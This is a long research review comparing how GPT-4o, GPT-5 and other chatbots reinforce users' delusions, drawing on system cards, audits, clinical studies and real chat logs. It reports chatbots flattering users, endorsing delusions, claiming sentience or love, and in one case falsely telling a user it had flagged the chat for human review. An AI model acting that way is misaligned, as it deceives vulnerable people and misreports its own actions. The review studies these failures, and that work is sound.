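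The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on OpenAI's automatic grading, but they are imprecise. Across the three areas examined (mental health, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot), clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable. If each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Such errors make two models look more alike than they are. If the true rate of undesired answers was 40% for GPT-4o and 20% for October GPT-5, the clinicians would report about 43% and 29%, so a 50% reduction would look like a reduction of about 33%. The true improvement over GPT-4o may therefore be larger than 39%.

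The clinicians may also have shared a bias. OpenAI didn't say whether they knew which model had written each answer. Some members of its clinician network had also written ideal answers or advised on the training, so they may have preferred the kind of answer they had recommended.

### Scores since October 2025

OpenAI has continued to publish mental-health scores, but it has changed the test. It still used the fixed conversations for GPT-5.2, and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.5% on them. With scores that high, the test could no longer detect much improvement.

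By May 2026, OpenAI was instead reporting a test with simulated users (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). The conversation develops in response to the model's answers, and a grader checks every answer, whereas the older test checked only the last one. This is closer to a delusional spiral because a model's early mistakes can affect what the user says next. But even a model that scores 98% would give two bad answers on average in a conversation with 100 answers.

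The table shows the share of acceptable answers. Where OpenAI published more than one score for a model, the later one comes second. A dash means these system cards give no score.

| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| August GPT-5 | 27.3%, 25.1% | – |
| October GPT-5 | 92.6%, 94.4% | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 75.3% |
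| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 100%, 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 99.9%, 99.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | – | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | – | 98.1% |

The models that most people used by default have scored well since October 2025, but the improvement was not steady. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI had made warmer, gave about twice as many unacceptable answers on the fixed conversations as October GPT-5 (11.7% against 5.6%). Under the sycophancy account, we would expect this if the warmer tone also made the model agree with users more. However, early results from live traffic suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better than October GPT-5, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in those results.

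Small differences in the table mean little, because scores can change even when the model doesn't. On a similar test of emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 scored 51% in October and 69% two weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different system cards, since the company's policies, graders and test conversations change over time.

### How well hard tests predict live traffic

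In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined whether tests like these predict what happens after release, using several kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5 reasoning models. In 13 cases, the rate of a behaviour in live traffic had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests built from difficult conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of them, about as many as guessing would.

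Replaying ordinary conversations worked better. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automatic grader then estimates how often the new model would misbehave. This method predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the method to forecast that unacceptable mental-health answers would fall from 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with Sol, a reduction of roughly 40%. On the harder test with simulated users, the share of unacceptable answers fell by 95%, from 18% to 0.9%. As in October 2025, the harder test showed a much larger improvement than the estimate for ordinary conversations.

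These forecasts are not directly comparable with the October 2025 estimate that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. If the categories were the same, the forecast number of bad answers would exceed the number of messages showing those signs. The later category may be broader, or the automatic grader may produce many false positives.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update, reported no increase in undesired mental-health answers in live tests. The company said it would investigate why its difficult tests and live tests gave different results.

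Outsiders can't check most of these figures. OpenAI wrote the standard for a good answer, trained its models to meet it and then graded them against it. It has published some unflattering results, including 27% for the August version of GPT-5 and 82% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, but it decides which comparisons to run and publish.

OpenAI could make the comparison missing from the October post by replaying old conversations. If it still has GPT-4o conversations from July 2025, it could cut each one off where the user expresses a delusion, then have GPT-4o and the August version of GPT-5 each write the next answer. Clinicians could grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would show whether the less sycophantic model reinforced fewer delusions in real conversations, though a single answer can't show whether the user would have later recovered or become more convinced.

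Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the method also works, although less well, with public collections of chats, so outside researchers could try it. The main difficulty would be finding enough relevant conversations. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a collection of a million messages would contain only about 100 such messages.

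## Tests with simulated users

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's score on the mental-health test that the August version of GPT-5 mostly failed, but outside researchers have compared the two models. The "user" in their tests is another language model, a fixed script or a researcher playing a part. The tests measure only what a chatbot writes to someone who seems deluded, not whether it harms a person.

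### The Princeton audit

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, ran 56 conversations, each with 20 messages and 20 replies. They used 14 opening messages. Five suggested mania or psychosis, including one in which the user said they had slept for two hours and that the elevators kept stopping on the floor they were thinking of. Five were about conspiracies, and four raised open-ended subjects such as the brain's magnetic field.

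A language model called Kimi K2 wrote all the later messages from the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who latches on to ideas and may be led into delusional thinking, but shouldn't steer the conversation there. The audit is therefore a good check on whether a chatbot adds to a delusion. It is less informative about people whose beliefs are already fixed, because the simulated user follows the chatbot's lead.

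Research assistants ran half of the conversations by copying messages by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT's chat interface. The other half ran through the API. Two assistants graded each conversation, looking for four negative and four positive behaviours in every reply. They scored each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong), and one reply could contain several. The table shows the average total score per reply. "Sycophancy" here means only overt praise or flattery.

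| Behaviour | GPT-4o, chat interface | GPT-5, chat interface | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalation | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| All positive behaviours | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |
| Pushback | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
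| Referral to help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In the chat interface, GPT-4o's negative score was about three times GPT-5's, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Delusion reinforcement was 70% lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and sycophancy was 53% lower. Both fell, as we would expect if sycophancy leads chatbots to reinforce delusions, but that alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

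Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 an average sycophancy score of 0.78 per turn, which they describe as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The score is weighted by strength, so a moderate compliment counts as 2, and the actual number of compliments may have been well below one per turn. GPT-5 still scored higher for flattery than for pushback. Its total for positive behaviours was only slightly above GPT-4o's, and chance could easily explain the difference.

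In one transcript, GPT-4o told a simulated user who was discussing vaccines that they weren't imagining a conspiracy. It offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering, and later a fake internal reply that denied everything. In another transcript, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the user to get help. The user eventually claimed to be calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at a hospital, all while still typing. GPT-5's advice was sound, but it went along with each step of a story that made little sense.

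The two models reinforced delusions about equally in the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. GPT-4o referred the user to help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more and more often. One assistant described a GPT-4o conversation that began with advice to seek professional help and then, after about the seventh turn, "started to escalate rapidly".

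The role-play completion account predicts GPT-4o's decline. However, Kimi K2's messages could also become more delusional as the conversation went on. A chatbot whose tendency to agree stayed constant would then have had more delusional material to agree with.

GPT-5's advantage also depended on the subject. When the conversation began with an open-ended intellectual question, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o. The audit included very few such conversations, but they most resemble Allan Brooks's.

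The two assistants often disagreed about individual replies. The correlation between their scores was 0.37 for delusion reinforcement and 0.21 for sycophancy, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, especially for sycophancy. The main results were the same with either assistant's grades and with GPT-5's.

### The chat interface and the API

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat interface. Its negative score was 12.70, compared with 7.40 in the chat interface, and its score for referring users to help was about 40 times lower. OpenAI describes the API models in this audit as the ones ChatGPT uses, so the difference may come from other parts of ChatGPT, such as the system prompt and safety filters.

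Routing may explain much of the difference between the chat and API results. From September 2025, ChatGPT could pass a GPT-4o user's sensitive messages to another model, and nothing suggests that the API did the same. Kirgis and colleagues date their API tests to early October but give no date for the chat tests. If the chat tests took place after routing began, a newer model may have written some of the replies that the researchers attributed to GPT-4o.

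Two details fit this explanation. In the chat interface, GPT-4o's negative score was higher than its positive score in all five conversations about conspiracies, but in only two of the five about mania or psychosis. Conversations about mania or psychosis are more likely to trigger routing. One assistant remarked that a GPT-4o conversation "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". If routing improved GPT-4o's scores, the threefold gap understates the difference between the two models. Through the API, GPT-4o's negative score was 6.5 times GPT-5's.

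Researchers often treat the chat interface as the more realistic test because the public uses it. It is more realistic for the autumn of 2025, but ChatGPT had no such routing in the spring, so people may have received answers closer to the API's then. The chat tests also used temporary chats, which leave out any effect of ChatGPT's memory.

GPT-5 showed no comparable gap. It did slightly worse in the chat interface than through the API, but the difference in its negative scores was well within the margin of error. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by applying the same adjustment to every model.

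### Two versions of GPT-5 under one name

The audit grew out of Spiral-Bench, an automated test by Sam Paech, a co-author of the audit. Spiral-Bench uses 30 opening messages, with Kimi K2 as the user and GPT-5 as the judge. Paech had run it in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's launch, so Kirgis and colleagues could compare his results for their 14 opening messages with their own API results from early October.

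The API name was the same both times, gpt-5-chat-latest, but the behaviour had reversed. In August, GPT-5's negative behaviours outweighed its positive ones by about ten to one. In October, the positive behaviours outweighed the negative ones by a similar margin. (These are the model judge's grades. The human graders' October scores were less lopsided, at 5.05 to 1.95.)

GPT-4o's results through the API were roughly the same in August and October. If Kimi K2 or the judge had changed between those dates, GPT-4o's scores should have shifted too, so the change was almost certainly in GPT-5.

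Both tests came after the August launch, so the launch can't explain the reversal. A better explanation is October GPT-5, which OpenAI deployed on 3 October with new training on mental distress. OpenAI says that gpt-5-chat-latest points to the version ChatGPT currently uses, so tests after that date probably used the new one. In the October tests, the model also scored well on calming the user down and referring them to help, which the new training was meant to improve. If the "early October" tests took place on the 1st or 2nd, an earlier, unannounced change would have to be responsible.

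The poor August results agree with OpenAI's own low score for August GPT-5, and count against a strong version of the sycophancy account for the same reason. However, the ten-to-one figure is a ratio of bad behaviour to good, and GPT-5 could have had that ratio even if it behaved badly far less often than GPT-4o.

Spiral-Bench's published scores seem to show a different pattern. The benchmark combines its ratings into a safety score from 0 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 led with scores above 86, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. One of DeepSeek's answers told the user to prick a finger and smear blood on a tuning fork.

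The most likely explanation is that these are two different models. OpenAI also offers developers a GPT-5 model that reasons before answering, separate from gpt-5-chat-latest, and the high score probably came from that one. If so, the score is weak evidence about the default model in ChatGPT.

Scores on Spiral-Bench also depend on the character Kimi K2 plays. *AI Induced Psychosis: A Shallow Investigation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on the benchmark but quite well with a different set of simulated users. A model can respond badly to an eager seeker and still respond sensibly to someone with more obvious symptoms.

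### Single messages in late August

The chat tests are undated, so they don't show whether GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o came from the August or the October training. A better-timed study by psychiatric researchers, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT's web version on 28 and 29 August 2025. August GPT-5 was in place by then, but OpenAI had not yet announced its routing of sensitive messages, and the October version was five weeks away.

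The researchers wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send, covering unusual beliefs, paranoia, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They matched each with a control message of similar length and structure but without the psychotic content. They sent every message once, in a fresh chat, to the paid version of GPT-5, to GPT-4o and to the free version available without an account.

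Two clinicians rated each reply 0 (completely appropriate), 1 (somewhat appropriate) or 2 (completely inappropriate) without knowing which version had written it. When their ratings differed by one point, Shen and colleagues used the more lenient one.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a worse rating after a psychotic message with the odds after a control message. The study's preprint gives these figures for each version separately:

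| Version | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, paid | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 |
| GPT-4o | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 |
| Free version | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 |

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports the same 43-fold and nine-fold figures from the final paper in *JAMA Psychiatry*.

An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so a ratio of 9 doesn't mean that a bad answer is nine times as likely. If 5% of replies to control messages were less than completely appropriate, the odds ratios would imply that the same was true of 32% of the paid GPT-5's replies to psychotic messages, 43% of GPT-4o's and 70% of the free version's. News outlets made the same mistake with an odds ratio from another of the study's analyses when they reported that the free version was "26 times more likely" to respond inappropriately.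 With the same 5% baseline, that ratio would correspond to a rate of about 58%, roughly 12 times the baseline.

GPT-5 did not do significantly better than GPT-4o. Amandeep Jutla, who co-wrote the study, said the team "didn't actually see any difference" between them (Dolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*). According to JAMA Network's announcement, the confidence intervals overlapped.

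But the study was too small to show that the two models were equally bad. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two estimates as independent, gives GPT-4o an odds ratio 1.6 times that of GPT-5, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 5 times. The data are compatible with no improvement in August or with one as large as the threefold gap in the Princeton audit.

The paid GPT-5 did significantly better than the free version, which Jutla also describes as GPT-5. This complicates comparing harm among free and paying users after the August switch. If free users received a weaker GPT-5, harm among them might not have fallen even if the paid GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. The size of this problem is uncertain because the researchers tested the free version without an account, and free users with accounts may have received better answers.

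In an exploratory analysis, grandiose and disorganised messages drew inappropriate answers more often than messages expressing other delusional ideas. Clinicians role-playing with GPT-5 for King's College London received one such answer to a grandiose message. According to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, one clinician claimed to be "the next Einstein" and described a made-up discovery called "Digitospirit". ChatGPT went along with it and offered to model related cryptocurrency investments.

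In the role-plays, GPT-5 seems less likely to detect a problem when the user is excited about an idea than when the user is frightened. The open-ended conversations in the Princeton audit point to the same weakness. But a few role-plays can't show how often this happens, and the name GPT-5 covers both the August and October versions.

### Why the audit and the clinicians' study differ

The Princeton audit found a large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but Shen and colleagues, who tested single messages, found no clear difference. Conversation length could explain why the results differ. In the audit, the models reinforced delusions to a similar degree for the first few turns, and a test with single messages can't capture what happens later. Jutla himself thinks single messages may underestimate the problem, because ChatGPT tends to do worse in long conversations.

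The researchers also measured different things. Shen and colleagues wanted a reply to recognise the symptoms, avoid reinforcing them, convey urgency and suggest where to get help, so a reply that rejected the delusion could still lose marks for failing to mention a doctor. Kirgis and colleagues counted reinforcement and referrals to help separately. They found that GPT-5 reinforced delusions much less than GPT-4o but referred users to help about as often. A single rating that combined the two would have shown a smaller improvement.

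The remaining possibility is that both results are accurate because they describe different versions of GPT-5. If the audit's chat tests took place after 3 October, much of the improvement could be due to the October training. The sycophancy account can be right only if a substantial part of the improvement dates from August. Shen and colleagues' results are consistent with that but provide little evidence for it.

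### Giving models a delusional past

Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of conversation history directly. They first needed a long delusional conversation, so in September 2025 one researcher talked to GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT's chat interface while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end of the 116 turns, the model was calling itself Anima, claiming to be becoming conscious, and helping Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

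The researcher had planned this escalation, so the transcript can't show how often GPT-5 would behave this way. But it does show that, before the October update, the August version contributed to a spiral in the same interface the public used, despite its training against sycophancy.

In December, the researchers sent five models the same test messages through the API, with no conversation history, the first 50 turns or all 116 turns. Each model received the earlier replies as if it had written them. Human raters scored the new replies from 0 to 3 for risk (accepting or adding to the delusion, encouraging Lee to act on it, or making misleading claims about AI) and from 0 to 3 for safety (such as questioning the belief or suggesting outside help).

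| Model | Score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

When Lee, the simulated user, asked GPT-4o whether it was conscious, with no earlier conversation, it said it was not. After the full conversation, it described itself as "an emergent mind". When Lee asked whether he might be unwell, it assured him that the glitches were real. Google's Gemini 3 Pro deteriorated similarly, and its risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08.

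GPT-5.2 Instant's scores, by contrast, improved with a longer history. Its risk score fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 after 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. When asked for experiments to check whether reality was a simulation, it suggested some perceptual tests if there was no history. After 50 turns, it refused and warned that the user's interpretations were becoming fixed. It later apologised for having gone along with the metaphors in earlier replies, although GPT-5 had written those replies.

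These results are some of the best evidence for the role-play completion account. The model and the test messages stayed the same, so GPT-4o's growing risk score must come from the conversation history. The test also used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates by almost a year the reward signal OpenAI blamed for the April update's sycophancy. That signal can't have caused the weakness, although later training may have made it worse.

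Grok 4.1 Fast's replies suggest that a model may need only a little story before it claims to love a user. When a user with no history said they loved it, Grok replied that it had no emotions. When the researchers added the name Anima and some shared discoveries to the message, Grok replied that it loved the user too. For some of its most harmful replies, its reasoning included the observation that the user seemed to be role-playing, but Grok never checked whether they were.

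A supporter of the sycophancy account could answer that a long history also gives the model more information about what Lee wants to hear. But GPT-5.2 intervened on the basis of the same information. Training clearly affects how a model uses a history. However, GPT-5.2 came out after OpenAI had begun training on mental distress, so its success may not be due to reduced sycophancy.

The researchers collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and message, and compared the three histories on 12 messages. When they generated five more replies for two of the combinations, the results were largely consistent. The test conversation was also far shorter than Allan Brooks's.

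### Praise, warmth and reinforcement

Many people who wanted GPT-4o back said newer models lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that claim with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They compared GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through the API. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, not a significant difference. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but less careful about giving advice (9.28 against 9.70).

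Some serious failures don't show up in the averages. In a script about a 17-year-old who self-harms, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis dropped to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini did worse, scoring 7.64 for the safety of its advice compared with GPT-4o's 9.68.

This suggests that a model can become better at detecting danger without becoming colder. But Keeman and Keeman had instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference users complained about. GPT-5-mini is also not the main GPT-5 model, and none of the scripts involved a delusion. The scores came from an automated tool that belonged to the first author's company and had not yet been independently validated against human experts.

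Nicholls and colleagues provide more relevant evidence because they scored warmth and praise separately from acceptance of the delusion. GPT-4o readily accepted Lee's delusions, averaging 2.13 out of 3, but it scored only 1.00 for praise and had the lowest warmth of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the most warmth, yet its risk score was only 0.26. Across all the replies, neither praise nor warmth rose consistently with risk.

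Similarly, in the Princeton audit, GPT-4o reinforced users' delusions almost twice as much through the API as in the chat interface, but it flattered users only slightly more, and the difference in flattery could be chance. Overt flattery is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a chatbot will reinforce a delusion.

This fits the sycophancy account if sycophancy also includes quietly adopting the user's view of the world. But adopting a deluded user's view is almost the same as reinforcing the delusion, so the account would be nearly true by definition. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to check whether a model's agreement with users on ordinary subjects predicts how it responds to delusions, which none of these studies did.

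## Real users' chat logs

In simulations, researchers decide what the user believes, whereas chat logs from people who came to harm record what chatbots told users who were actually losing touch with reality, sometimes over many months. People share these logs because something went wrong, so the logs can't show how often ordinary conversations go the same way.

### Nineteen logs and 28 codes

Moore and colleagues, half of them at Stanford University, collected logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their relatives linked to a chatbot. Some came through a survey open from September 2025 to January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

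The researchers read samples of the logs and settled on 28 codes, each for one kind of behaviour by the user or the chatbot. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and the rest required at least 9.

The table gives the average of the 19 people's rates, so that one log with 121,415 messages doesn't dominate. To check Gemini's coding, three of the researchers independently coded each of 560 messages. The last column shows how often at least two of the three agreed with Gemini when it found a match in those messages.

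| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Matches that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Raised metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
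| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

Gemini's labels matched the human majority's on 77.9% of the messages, and most of its errors were false alarms. Among 280 messages picked at random, the humans flagged the behaviour in question in 25 and Gemini flagged it in 49. Many of the true rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones, especially for grand significance, though the figure for claims of sentience is more reliable.

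Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The share of chatbot messages that showed some form of sycophancy is more than 80% in the introduction but more than 70% in a caption. The rate at which chatbots encouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts is a third in one place and 17% in another. The lower figure may be a mistake, since it matches the share of cases in which they discouraged violence (16.7%). Only two of the 19 people wrote more than four messages expressing violent thoughts, so either rate is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

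Praise in 65% of messages isn't strong evidence for the sycophancy account, because the study has no comparison group. ChatGPT may have praised contented users just as often. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes describe these 19 people and can't distinguish delusional chats from others.

### How the spirals began

The researchers' summaries of the logs suggest that delusional spirals can start in more than one way. One user was brainstorming inventions, and the chatbot encouraged pseudoscientific ones, such as hair that works as an antenna for consciousness. This fits the sycophancy account. Another user came to believe they had found a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. That spiral seems to have started with an error, much like the spirals that random falsehoods caused in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

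Other spirals began with fiction. One user who was writing a screenplay grew attached to a recurring character, asked the chatbot to play the part, and fell in love with the chatbot after it wrote love letters. Another wrote stories about cosmology and eventually identified the chatbot with a mystical being in them. The role-play completion account fits these logs better, because the users had asked for a story and the chatbot kept telling it after they began to believe it.

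The chatbots also endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages, while users did so in 15.5% of theirs. This gap may suggest that the chatbots did more than echo their users, but chatbots also tend to write longer messages, which gives each one more room for a delusional statement.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. A chatbot that steered users towards continued engagement could produce this pattern, but so could a user in love, who would both invite such messages and keep talking. The link was about as strong for users' romantic messages as for the chatbot's, which suggests that the chatbot's behaviour isn't the whole explanation.

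### Too little GPT-5 to compare

About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content, but Moore and colleagues say they don't have enough data to conclude that the two models differ.

The comparison is partly between different people, so more messages alone wouldn't fix this. One person used GPT-5 for 71% of their messages with a known model, and a rough calculation from the log sizes suggests this person supplied about two-fifths of GPT-5 messages. If that user was unusually deluded, GPT-5 would look bad for that reason alone.

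GPT-5's small share of the sample doesn't show that it caused fewer spirals either. The model had been available for only a few months when the survey closed, and people need time to recognise that they have been harmed. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample would not include any conversation in which GPT-5 had prevented a spiral.

Researchers could still use the logs for a better comparison. Eleven of them have dates and cover at least 346 days each, so researchers could check whether the chatbot's replies to the same person changed within a few days of the switches on 28 April and 7 August 2025. If the replies in several logs changed suddenly at the same time, it would be hard to attribute the change to the users.

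### A million words with Allan Brooks

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied one case in more depth. He obtained the full transcript of Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT, more than a million words, and analyzed it with automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness".

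Brooks's conversation began after the April rollback, so these figures describe the restored GPT-4o, not the update OpenAI withdrew. They suggest the restored version could still be extremely agreeable. If we take 85% as the sycophancy rate in Chandra and colleagues' model, the tipping point is about 52% confidence, so almost any user who leaned towards the false belief would, on average, become more convinced of it.

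But "unwavering agreement" doesn't have to mean agreement with something false, and automatic classifiers can overcount, as Gemini did with the 19 logs. Adler's figures also lack a baseline. Applying the same classifiers to an ordinary user's chats from May 2025 would show whether 85% was unusual. If ChatGPT agreed just as steadily with people who never became deluded, its agreement could not by itself explain why Brooks became deluded.

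Adler also found that, after Brooks realised ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, the chatbot falsely told him that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI and that the chat had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). Although Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

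This episode comes close to the test of sincere doubt that would help distinguish the rival accounts. ChatGPT defended the story when Brooks asked for reality checks in the middle of it, but agreed with him once he had firmly rejected it. The change fits the sycophancy account, since the chatbot followed his new opinion. Yet it also invented an emergency report, with flags and a human review, which looks like the next scene in a drama about a dangerous AI, so both agreement and storytelling may have contributed.

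Adler attributes such cases to a mixture of product design, the model's tendencies, how some people use chatbots and the support that companies provide. According to Nolan, Adler found that OpenAI's support staff answered Brooks's detailed complaints with largely generic messages, including advice about personalisation settings. Those replies came after Brooks had been harmed, so they can't explain his spiral, but a better response might have helped OpenAI catch other cases.

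### Replaying real histories to newer models

Because a log records only one model's replies, many of the same researchers built *DelusionEval* from the logs of 18 users to see how other models would have answered the same people. It contains 589 distinct stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long. The tested model receives the real conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, then writes the next reply. For the user's next message, it again receives the original conversation, so it never sees its own earlier reply. GPT-5.1 scores each reply for one of 16 behaviours.

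The table shows the share of replies with each kind of behaviour. "Delusional behaviour" combines endorsing delusions, implying sentience, misrepresenting abilities and raising metaphysical themes. Figures marked "about" come from the published rates for individual behaviours or from differences between models.

| Model | Sycophancy | Delusional behaviour | Endorsing delusions only |
|---|---|---|---|
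| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | about 21% | 32.3% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 35.5% | 50.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | about 33% | about 49% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | about 21% | 15.6% | 1.2% |
| Original replies in the logs | 62.2% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is large and doesn't depend on any one person's log. However, the table has no row for August GPT-5, the model needed to measure the effect of reducing sycophancy. By March 2026, OpenAI had spent months training its models on conversations about mental distress, and that training could be the main reason GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed delusions.

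All the rates come from unusually difficult conversations. The researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new reply would look better. This largely explains why GPT-4o scored 50.3% while the original replies, most of them also from GPT-4o, scored 86.2%. ChatGPT's memory, its system prompt or a different version of GPT-4o may also account for some of the gap.

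The test used conversations that GPT-4o had handled badly, but this selection is unlikely to explain most of its gap with GPT-5.4, because the same histories are hard for many models. Some models from other companies did worse than GPT-4o, with Gemini 2.5 Pro showing delusional behaviour in 64.1% of replies and Grok 4.20 in about 70%.

Because the test never includes the model's own earlier replies, it also doesn't show how a whole conversation would go. If a model's first reply said that the user's discovery isn't real, the user might calm down, but in the next test item the user continues as though the model had never said it. The method may therefore understate how much a good model would help. It could also miss how one bad reply leads to another.

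The judge, GPT-5.1, may also have been lenient with GPT-5.4, because both models come from OpenAI and probably learned similar standards. In an earlier check against human coders, GPT-5.1 was about as accurate as Gemini, but that check used the original logs, not GPT-5.4's replies. GPT-5.1 doesn't favour every OpenAI model, since it graded GPT-4o harshly. Human graders could settle whether it favoured GPT-5.4.

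### Equal sycophancy, half the delusional behaviour

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 were about equally sycophantic, at around 21%, but GPT-5.4 showed half as much delusional behaviour. This seems to count against the sycophancy account, because something other than sycophancy must have changed.

The totals are equal, but the models differ greatly on some individual behaviours. GPT-4 Turbo gave the user or their ideas grand significance in 23.6% of the relevant replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 6.7%. Summarising what the user had said rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, but a chatbot that restates a user's point may only be checking that it has understood. If we average only the other four behaviours, sycophancy falls from about 23% to 18%, a reduction of about a fifth, which is still much smaller than the halving of delusional behaviour.

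If we also leave out praise and encouragement, the average falls from about 10% to 4%, slightly more than the fall in delusional behaviour. There is a case for leaving them out, because the judge counted harmless replies under this code, such as GPT-5.4 Nano congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety.

What remains is mostly grand significance, which has the drawback of overlapping with delusion. Moore and colleagues' codebook illustrates both grand significance and delusional thinking by the chatbot with the same sentence, which tells a user that they "birthed the age of conscious emergence". If sycophancy means telling people that they have a cosmic role, it will rise and fall with delusion reinforcement.

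The two totals are also hard to compare because the researchers scored sycophancy and delusional behaviour on different, partly overlapping sets of histories. The two models may be equally sycophantic with a user who describes a screenplay but not with one who claims to travel faster than light. The researchers could test this by scoring each reply for both kinds of behaviour.

The results for other companies' models favour the sycophancy account more. The researchers tested 18 configurations, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Calculated from their published rates, the correlation between sycophancy and delusional behaviour is about 0.92. Praise and encouragement alone have a correlation of about 0.69 with endorsing delusions. Nicholls and colleagues found no consistent link between praise and risk, but they compared only five models.

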